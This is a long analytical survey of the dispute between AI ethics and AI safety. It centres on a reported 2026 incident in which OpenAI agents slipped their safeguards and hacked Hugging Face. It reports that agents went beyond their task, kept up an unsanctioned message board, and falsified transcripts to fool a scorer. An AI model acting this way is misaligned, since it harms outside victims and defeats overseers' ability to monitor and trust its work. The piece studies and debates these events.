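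The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect gave no protection here, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But they had already explained, in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that they expected jobs to change slowly because of slow adoption, and that they relied on resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to deal with misuse. They prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which depends on a single chokepoint. The break-in gives some support to this view, since the victim raised the alarm. Platformer reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's for this.

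### Loss of control or negligence

People worried about catastrophe saw the break-in as confirming an old prediction. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that such an event was long expected and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent it. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Agent Swarms* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, described the break-in as potentially "the clearest warning shot we ever get for loss of control". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, used it to renew his call for an international ban on superintelligence.

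Others blamed the incident on poor safety practices at OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said the company had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented it, and that talk of autonomous machines conveniently absolved the company. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick reports that the security expert Dan Guido called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and she agrees that people had failed to secure the system.

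OpenAI's own reports support much of this. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board, but the managers who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Staff accidentally wiped the board when they rebuilt the software store, and agents had made another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several missed warnings. So nobody has shown that these agents could escape from a carefully built enclosure. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped before and that staff could not patch every hole "a creative AI" might find. Saunders quotes the remark in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* and rightly cautions that it comes from one person.

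Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next. Cools said the system had followed its instructions, yet nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face, and some agents had noted that the attack was probably outside their task. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training, during which cheating had become more common and been rewarded. It concluded, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, that alignment had failed as much as security. That explanation suits OpenAI, for the reason Khlaaf gives, but METR read more than a thousand of the agents' logs and also found agents recognising that the attack was out of scope.

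The two accounts are compatible. A company carelessly let out agents that behaved in ways the company did not intend and did not notice for days. An open letter to Congress hosted by Public Citizen (2026) both blames OpenAI's decisions and calls the episode an unprecedented demonstration of the need for better testing and security.

This falls well short of evidence for extinction. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote, in an article that Common Dreams summarises, that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior" from OpenAI's staff, but METR's findings suggest something narrower. The agents researched how to alter their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained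 small falsifications. By Cuofano's account, the agents showed little interest in hiding the broader operation from human investigators. Such logs need careful reading in any case. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out that a model works in mathematics and outputs English, which makes its messages look eerily like conversation between people.

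### Fear as advertising

Critics were calling such warnings marketing long before July. In *AGI Funny Business (Model)*, a podcast episode with the journalist Brian Merchant, Bender and Hanna (2024) discussed the years when OpenAI's only business plan seemed to be artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people at most mental work. By their account, investors put in money on the promise that the models would eventually work out how to make a profit.

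Klonick applied the charge to the break-in, borrowing the word "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that advertises a product by accepting an industry's grandest claims. OpenAI's first announcement described models so capable and persistent that they had fought their way out. OpenAI then brought the victim into a programme for customers who want the same models for defence. Klonick thinks OpenAI described a failure in the way most useful to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, though she does not think it staged the attack.

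Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the idea of a deliberate stunt "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, and law enforcement had become involved. He took Klonick's kind of argument more seriously, but doubted that any gain in reputation could outweigh the harm of selling a product that might attack other companies. His doubt is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier, but an investor might reason differently, and neither writer offers evidence about how investors or customers reacted.

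Resignations are better evidence of sincerity. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic and accused both his employers of gambling with people's lives. Neither man is likely to have been trying to promote his company. Their resignations don't prove them right, though, and other former employees disagree with them, including Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI. Some people who leave also gain a commercial interest in the risks they describe. Ariel Herbert-Voss, once a security hire at OpenAI, told KQED that such attacks are very hard to defend against, which was one reason for leaving to found a security company.

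Pauses hurt the companies themselves, although none has published a figure for its losses. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the model responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs, in addition to the pause on Astra. A company that wanted only the appeal of a dangerous product could have kept training. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to stop anyway. Other delays came from the government and so aren't evidence of what the executives believe. Klonick reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and that OpenAI held back a model at the government's request.

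The charge of regulatory capture, which Timnit Gebru has also made, is most convincing on open models, which anyone can download and run, because they compete with the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. According to Platformer, Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on open models and OpenAI has reportedly sought restrictions on Chinese ones. But OpenAI also signed a letter defending open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied wanting to ban them as a category. Newton gives a real safety argument for treating open models differently, which is that a company can suspend a customer who misuses a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one. Companies that support open models have interests too, and Newton describes the alliance that Nvidia set up for them after the attack as mostly a lobbying effort.

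The AI Kill Switch Act, the first bill to follow the break-in, does not look like regulatory capture, because it would burden the largest companies and spare their smaller rivals. It would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that a kill switch is designed for a machine that is too powerful, while the actual problems were disabled safeguards, unclear liability and a lack of outside oversight. She has a point, because a company cannot stop an attack it has not noticed. But by her own description, the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, the first of the better remedies she lists.

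People's motives for giving a warning don't show whether it is true. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but say that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### Sincere but mistaken

After Coxon resigned, Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that everyone seemed to see the alarmed insiders as either good geniuses or evil ones. They wrote that few people had considered that the warnings might be "sincere but simply wrong", and also bad for safety. They concede that at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, and that governments never carried out most of them. They also concede that security researchers rarely model catastrophic failures of the internet, and that Amodei's warning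 that swarms of agents might take over all of it deserves study. They disagree with him about existential risk because they think AI amplifies dangers society already faces. In an earlier essay, they argue that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy.

That last argument also counts against dismissing the warnings. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe well, nobody can show that it is negligible, and someone still has to decide how much precaution is justified.

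Other writers explain the error through history or culture. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as disasters that people expected to end civilisation, and notes that civilisation has survived. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of the apocalyptic mood, but it is weak evidence about any particular danger, since nobody would be left to observe it if one of the predictions had come true. The essay itself says that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

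Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls runaway AI a science-fiction trope and suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in sentences about AI to see how much more plausible they become. For example, AI that could design a deadly virus could also design vaccines. But a vaccine has to be made and delivered after the virus has begun to spread, and a technology that will probably help can still carry a serious risk.

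Ball argues that the technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. If he is right, sincerity and self-interest are hard to tell apart, and a resignation is weaker evidence against the charge of hype than it appears.

### The charge that critics understate AI

People worried about catastrophe accuse the critics of their own kind of hype, which is talking the technology down. Newton calls this "denialism". He answers three arguments that strangers on the social network Bluesky sent him after the break-in: that it was marketing, that a program without intentions is nothing to worry about, and that the models had merely absorbed stories about hackers. His replies are mostly sound. For example, a database has still been stolen even if the program that stole it had no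 intentions. But refuting those strangers does not refute Khlaaf or Klonick.

Scott Alexander makes a broader complaint in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten. He says sceptics used to claim that AI would become dangerous only if somebody could "magically" obtain billions of dollars of computing power, enlarge the models a thousandfold and stop them from making things up. Companies then obtained the billions by ordinary means. He is right that many people treated a problem that money could solve as impossible. The sceptics' doubts about stopping models from making things up have held up better, as METR's trouble with its AI assistants suggests.

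The critics have motives too. Bender and Hanna sell a book and, in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis*, defend ridicule as a way to keep technology companies' claims in check. Ridicule can discredit a false claim, but it gives the people who use it little reason to notice when a claim has become true. These incentives are weaker than those of a company selling shares, and neither proves bad faith.

The facts support the charge of understatement against anyone who says these systems cannot act effectively without direction, but not against the critics who blame OpenAI's management. Klonick plays down the agents' skill, but she asks for independent audits of how companies contain their models and for security standards for internal tests. She notes that people can want these measures without expecting the models to go rogue.

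## The argument that catastrophic risk should come first

Many people in AI safety accept that present harms are real and still think that catastrophic risk deserves more money and effort. They make a rough estimate of the value of working on a problem by multiplying how much harm it could do, how likely that harm is, and how much of the risk the work would remove. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people and has a 1% chance of happening, and a research programme would remove a hundredth of that chance. The programme would save 500,000 lives on average, more than almost any campaign against a present harm could save. But if any of the three numbers is a hundred times too high, the estimate of lives saved is also a hundred times too high.

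### Counting only people now alive

This argument can be made without longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make it for the United States using the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, to get a total of about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

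They then propose a set of measures, including monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the measures would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, and work out the benefit as follows:

- The reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
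- Since the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is about $517 billion.

The measures are therefore worth the money even if one ignores the benefits to foreigners and future generations. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

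The weakest estimate is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, they imagine a very large set of worlds that fit the current evidence, and say it seems plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They would spend up to $10 billion on AI but don't estimate separately how much that would reduce the risk. By their cautious method, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody could check afterwards whether the spending had achieved it.

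Their calculation also doesn't put catastrophe first. A government that followed the method would fund every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, which could include an audit of faulty welfare software.

### Counting the far future

Longtermists can make a much stronger claim. Suppose the future could hold a thousand times as many people as are alive today, with lives as good as ours. If we simply add up everyone's welfare, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 is worth as much as the welfare of everyone now alive. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) frames the dispute precisely as a question about the largest welfare loss the current generation should accept, or the largest gain it should forgo, to avoid a catastrophe that drastically shrinks the future population.

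Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would vote such a government out. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would.

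Their objection holds for governments, but private foundations do not need voters' consent. Longtermism therefore still matters to the dispute over AI, because foundations have paid for much of the safety research. Not all longtermists accept simply adding up future lives, however, and some care more about preventing future suffering than about the number of future people.

### A lower bar for larger dangers

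In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price starts from the safety engineering rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule follows from simple arithmetic. If a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a harm of size *H*, it is worth taking whenever the harm's probability exceeds *c/H*. A harm a thousand times larger therefore justifies the same precaution at a thousandth of the probability.

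Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk.

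He also argues that the two sides of the debate should not face the same burden of proof. Emergency doctors order heart tests for many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be far worse than a false alarm, so Price thinks those who want to set the risk aside must meet the higher standard.

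The comparison with aviation is weak. Airlines can tolerate a few serious accidents a year because investigators learn from each one, and nothing in AI development corresponds to a single flight. A limit on acceptable risk must also account for what people gain by taking the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns scientific experiments, accepts that any sensible conclusion requires weighing the benefits, but adds that large benefits cannot make a risk negligible.

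Price's rule is sound as a reason to investigate, but it does not establish how much to spend or that the larger danger should come first. Present harms are already happening, so they meet any probability threshold.

A familiar objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can demand almost anything by threatening a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerous soon, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance.

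### How to divide 100 units

Catastrophic risk may matter more than present harms without deserving all the money. Suppose a society divides 100 units of money between catastrophic risk, with a weight of 10, and present harms, with a weight of 1. If every unit does as much good as the one before, each unit spent on catastrophic risk is worth ten spent on present harms, and the best split is 100 to 0.

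Usually the first units do the most good, because people take the easiest opportunities first. A simple way to represent this is to make the value of spending on a cause equal to its weight times the logarithm of the amount. If *x* units go to catastrophic risk, the total value is

10 ln *x* + ln(100 − *x*).

The split is best when moving a unit either way gains nothing, which happens when 10/*x* = 1/(100 − *x*). This gives *x* = 1000/11, so about 91 units go to catastrophic risk and 9 to present harms. The fact that one cause is more important therefore does not by itself justify neglecting the other.

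The weights matter a great deal, though. At a million to one, a ratio that longtermist calculations can easily produce, present harms would get about a ten-thousandth of a unit. They would still get something because the logarithm makes the first bit of spending on any cause extremely valuable. A different curve could reduce their share to zero. People who count only those now alive will usually arrive at less lopsided weights.

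The split also applies to everyone's combined spending. If other people already spend 20 units on present harms, a donor who accepts these weights should give everything to catastrophic risk, and a donor who sees the opposite imbalance should give everything to present harms. A foundation that funds only one cause may therefore be correcting an imbalance in total spending.

Brennan compares this to picking the low apples from many trees instead of stripping the tree that has the most. Open Philanthropy generally divides its money this way between charities that mostly help people now and charities that mostly help people in the future. That answers the charge that it ignores people alive today, but malaria nets don't help people harmed by AI, such as someone jailed because of a faulty face-recognition program.

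### How well grounded the probabilities are

The strongest attack on the argument targets its second number. One of the main reasons to expect a catastrophe is that advanced AI systems might seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but says this argument needs the much stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

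Thorstad finds two leading arguments for the stronger claim inadequate. The first is that goals are hard to specify. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model, it replied that it would not cause unnecessary harm. The second argument is a mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed, for a simplified model, that under most possible sets of values an agent does better to avoid being shut down, because that keeps its options open. Thorstad objects that the number of possible values is little evidence of which values training will produce, just as the many ways to harm an old woman who wants to cross the street do not make a decent passer-by more likely to harm her.

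His test of GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model can state a rule and then break it, as some of the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in a month after his paper. But those agents showed no sign of trying to rule people, so the gap Thorstad identifies remains.

Thorstad has shown that these arguments do not prove their conclusion, but not that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Price answers the general complaint about ungrounded numbers by noting that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. Thorstad thinks so much political concern requires an equally strong argument. The two views are easier to reconcile if the probability required depends on the action proposed. Even a modest probability of catastrophe can justify a modest research budget, but it takes a much stronger case to justify halting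 a technology that might cure diseases.

### People already harmed

Critics also object to adding up harms this way at all. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the fear of "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist whom Brennan quotes, says longtermism straightforwardly implies that we should protect future people even if that means neglecting or harming people today.

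Brennan replies that most of us already care about people who do not exist yet. Much of the case for cutting carbon emissions depends on them, even though higher petrol prices hurt poor drivers now. This is a good defence of counting future people, but it answers only part of the complaint. If management software underpays a worker, the worker has a claim against the employer, and a larger danger elsewhere does not weaken that claim. Multiplying stakes by probability can help a donor decide where to give, but it cannot excuse a company from repairing damage it has done.

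### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and Torres extend the criticism to the movement's origins. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ideas in the bundle include that people should enhance themselves with technology, settle space and create new kinds of mind, and that superhuman AI is coming. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarises their paper, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

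Brennan accepts part of Torres's argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Knowing about these shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the debate. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

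An argument's origins can't show that it is false, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation about living Americans doesn't depend on any of the seven outlooks. Origins matter more when deciding whose aims an AI system should pursue. If the people who choose those aims all want a future of digital minds in space, everyone else has good reason to demand a say in choosing them.

Brennan goes too far in the other direction by claiming that the dispute is about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Just before this, Brennan takes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes extinction, and says that someone who is not a longtermist should perhaps give climate a little more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both people in this example accept the same probability, so only their philosophy can explain why their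 conclusions differ.

### Charges against AI ethics

People in AI safety have their own doubts about whether AI ethics work makes any difference. One complaint is that ethics teams at technology companies do public relations, and many researchers on those teams partly agree. Meredith Whittaker, who used to work on AI ethics at Google, joked on Twitter in 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke but needed approval from PR, legal and "our partners in the Department of Defense". Vox reported that most AI ethics experts surveyed did not expect the leading companies to change how they develop AI.

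Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, gives the fullest version of this complaint. He calls the principles that governments and companies had published in dozens of statements meaningless, isolated and toothless. Words like "fairness" are so vague that a company can define them to suit a product it has already designed. Engineers' degree courses and the industry they work in mostly ignore ethics. There is no penalty for breaking a principle. Google, for example, announced an outside council in 2019 to review its AI work but gave it no power to stop a project. Munn also cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions.

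Munn concludes that the principles are a dangerous distraction, because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work. This is the distraction argument applied to part of AI ethics. Despite his title, he criticizes only codes and guidelines. He praises the *Gender Shades* audit of face-analysis programs and "datasheets" that record where training data came from and what it is fit for. He also wants lawsuits, fines and bans.

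Roytburg and Miller describe another charge, the "scoping argument", which holds that an engineer cannot easily turn a call for justice or inclusivity into a change to a model or its training. The charge has some merit, and Munn agrees that translating contested values into technical rules is hard. But a demand can be precise without being a job for engineers, such as the demand that companies pay their data labelers a living wage. AI safety has the opposite problem, because its researchers can measure a model's score on a test more easily than they can show that the score reflects safety. Critics call confusing the two "safetywashing".

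The best answer to all these charges is that some ethics work has changed products. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the programs from *Gender Shades* for their 2019 paper *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and these still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The contrast suggests that public criticism caused much of the improvement, since general technical progress should have helped all five companies.

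Some laws also require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law does not require them to stop using a tool that does badly.

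## Arguments for treating present harms and catastrophic risks together

Ranking catastrophic risk above or below present harms requires telling the two apart. Some writers say that people have drawn this line badly, or that present harms can grow into a catastrophe. Others want one research field to address both, or argue that the AI ethics and AI safety communities can act together while disagreeing about why. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

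### A badly drawn line

In 2020, the two sides were usually called "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone found that year that writers meant several things by these words, sometimes within one definition. For example, Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already grappling with, but long-term issues by technology, as those that would arise mainly once AI was much more advanced.

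Prunkl and Whittlestone ask four questions about a piece of research instead:

- Capabilities: does it concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
- Certainty: do people understand these effects well, or are they speculative?
- Extremity: does it cover effects of any size, or mainly very large ones?

Each answer is a matter of degree. The answers also affect one another, because studying the largest dangers usually means tolerating some speculation.

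Two real topics show what the questions can do. One is governments' use of face recognition to watch their citizens. The other is "scalable oversight", which means finding ways for people to supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe one method for studying it, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. The ordinary person tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then judges the result. The hope is that techniques that succeed here will also work on tasks for which no expert exists. A rough placing of both topics looks like this:

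| | Face-recognition surveillance | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's systems | Mainly future systems, though the experiments use today's |
| Impacts | From now to many decades ahead | Mostly later |
| Certainty | High for wrongful arrests, low for lasting effects on political freedom | Low for the danger, higher for each experiment |
| Extremity | From one person's arrest to permanent repression | Up to the loss of human control |

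Surveillance and oversight both matter to present harms and catastrophic risks, although surveillance is usually classed as AI ethics and oversight as AI safety. The possible harms of surveillance span almost the whole range of timing, certainty and extremity. A wrongful arrest is a present harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points out that a repressive regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe under Toby Ord's definition. Oversight is easier to classify, but a technique that let patients check a chatbot's medical advice would be useful now.

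Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two labels lead researchers to neglect topics that fit neither, especially the long-run effects of ordinary AI. They ask, for example, whether injustices caused by current software could make inequality permanent. They do this kind of research themselves, so they have some interest in calling it neglected, though they say they chose it because so few others had.

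The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman machines with a survey in which experts did not expect such machines soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on the machines arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the danger yet.

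"Long-term" has since become misleading even about timing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants people to drop the term, noting that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the decisive advance about three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, described the UK's AI Safety Summit as looking to a future "hundreds of years from now", though many of the people she was criticising expected that future within their lifetimes.

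Bristow and colleagues reject the division into two camps. A longer version of their article, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), lists seven questions on which people disagree, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether companies benefit from talk of extinction. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, which two camps cannot represent. Bristow and colleagues also warn that sorting people into camps removes "surprising validators", people whom one side trusts and who sometimes vouch for the other.

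But most of the 128 combinations may be rare. If people who answer yes to one question usually answer yes to the next, two camps are a fair summary, and only surveys can show whether they do. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* itself says that the main difference is arguably how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control. It says that disputes about urgency, money and regulation follow from this, which comes very close to describing a single dividing line. A more detailed description of people's views makes it easier to find neglected topics and pointless quarrels, but it does not resolve this disagreement.

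### Present harms that build towards catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken institutions and trust until society collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived. If accumulative catastrophes are possible, people who work on present harms may also be helping to prevent one, even if they don't intend to.

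Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject most talk of existential risk, take up her idea in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds up the decline of journalism. The effects on society will take years to appear, and people get used to this kind of decay because it is gradual and happens everywhere.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a related argument with Ord's concept of an existential risk factor. A risk factor would not destroy humanity by itself, but it makes something else more likely to, or makes people less able to respond. War between great powers is the standard example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They describe several routes from existing AI to catastrophe, one of which runs through social media:

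1. Companies train recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees, to keep people on the site as long as possible.
2. Anger holds people's attention, so the systems promote content that provokes it. The public becomes more polarised, and false stories spread further.
3. People lose trust in governments and political institutions.
4. When a pandemic comes, fewer people accept quarantine, masks and vaccines.
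5. The disease does more damage than it otherwise would, and if the pathogen is dangerous enough, civilisation never recovers.

The evidence for the early steps is fairly good, though it does not establish how large the effects are. In 2016, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather large groups of like-minded users and gradually make them more receptive to disinformation. This shows that somebody could exploit the system, but it is harder to know how many people changed their minds as a result.

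The last link is the weakest. Covid brought widespread misinformation and vaccine refusal, yet civilisation did not come close to collapse. A pathogen that threatened the whole species would probably frighten most people into staying at home, whatever they had read online. The link is more plausible for a disease that spreads unnoticed and kills slowly, because people could go on disbelieving in it for longer.

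Even a small effect might matter. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3%. If misinformation raised that risk by a tenth, it would add 0.3 percentage points, which is a great deal when the stakes are extinction. If it raised the risk by a thousandth, it would add 0.003 points. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate the size of the effect. They present their argument as a hypothesis and deliberately leave out ways AI might reduce the same risks, such as by helping people plan a response.

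Some of their other routes to catastrophe have fewer steps. Governments that fear losing an AI race might skip safety work, and if they were still skipping it when somebody built a human-level system, the consequences could be disastrous. This route does not depend on a chain of effects on public opinion, but it does require advanced AI, which critics doubt will be developed.

The argument gives people who fear extinction a good reason to care about some present harms, particularly damage to public information and to relations between states. It gives them much less reason to care about a bank's biased loan program, which could ruin many applicants without making a collapse more likely. Many people in AI ethics would also say that it gives the wrong reason to care about the harms it does cover, since the victims' claims matter whatever happens later.

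### One field for both

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would settle the question with a definition they call the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A bias audit would then count as AI safety research, just as a study of deceptive models would. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but in practice use a narrower one, in which the field is about catastrophes caused by future systems.

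To argue that the broad definition is better, they imagine research communities organised in different ways. In the Safe Scenario, researchers choose projects, and governments choose expert advisers, by how much each would reduce harm from AI. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. They conclude that the Safe Scenario would prevent more harm, because the Catastrophic Scenario sets aside some useful work and experts before anyone has considered their merits. They also imagine a community that accepts only engineering methods, which would exclude philosophical work on whether AI systems might seek power.

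Almost by definition, a community that always picks the most useful project will do at least as well as one that picks the same way from fewer projects. But real funders have to guess which projects are most useful, and they disagree for the same reasons that already divide AI ethics and AI safety. A longtermist could adopt the Safety Conception, make the usual calculations and fund almost nothing except work on extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognize this possibility and accept it, since that work would then have been chosen for its usefulness. They suspect that extinction work would not prove the most useful, but they don't argue for this.

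They have a stronger argument based on how the research is done. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text they learned from, so it would be odd to split the study of these outputs between two fields. Researchers can also check work on existing systems more easily than claims about future ones. If research had to address future catastrophe to count as AI safety, two teams could run similar experiments and only the one that mentioned superintelligence would qualify.

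A joint field based on this definition would also leave out some of the AI ethics movement's central concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that much work on the ethics of AI is not about reducing harm. Some of it concerns who has the right to exercise power through these systems. Some is about justice for people a system has already harmed, or about giving a rejected applicant an explanation that lets her challenge the decision. None of this counts as AI safety on their definition unless it also prevents harm.

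In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed uniting the two fields through a shared method. They argued that the technical agenda then dominating AI safety was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which considers an AI system together with the people, institutions and uses around it, could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument, since both faulty training and poor communication between OpenAI's teams contributed to it, and someone who studied only the model would have missed the poor communication. Still, researchers who share this approach can disagree completely about whether to apply it to hiring software or to runaway agents.

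People can also use the same word while disagreeing about what to do. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. Both were meant to make AI safe, but the blueprint called for independent audits and protection against discrimination, while the bill concentrated on mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different communities to share without agreeing on its meaning. That looseness helps people start talking, but legislators eventually have to define the term.

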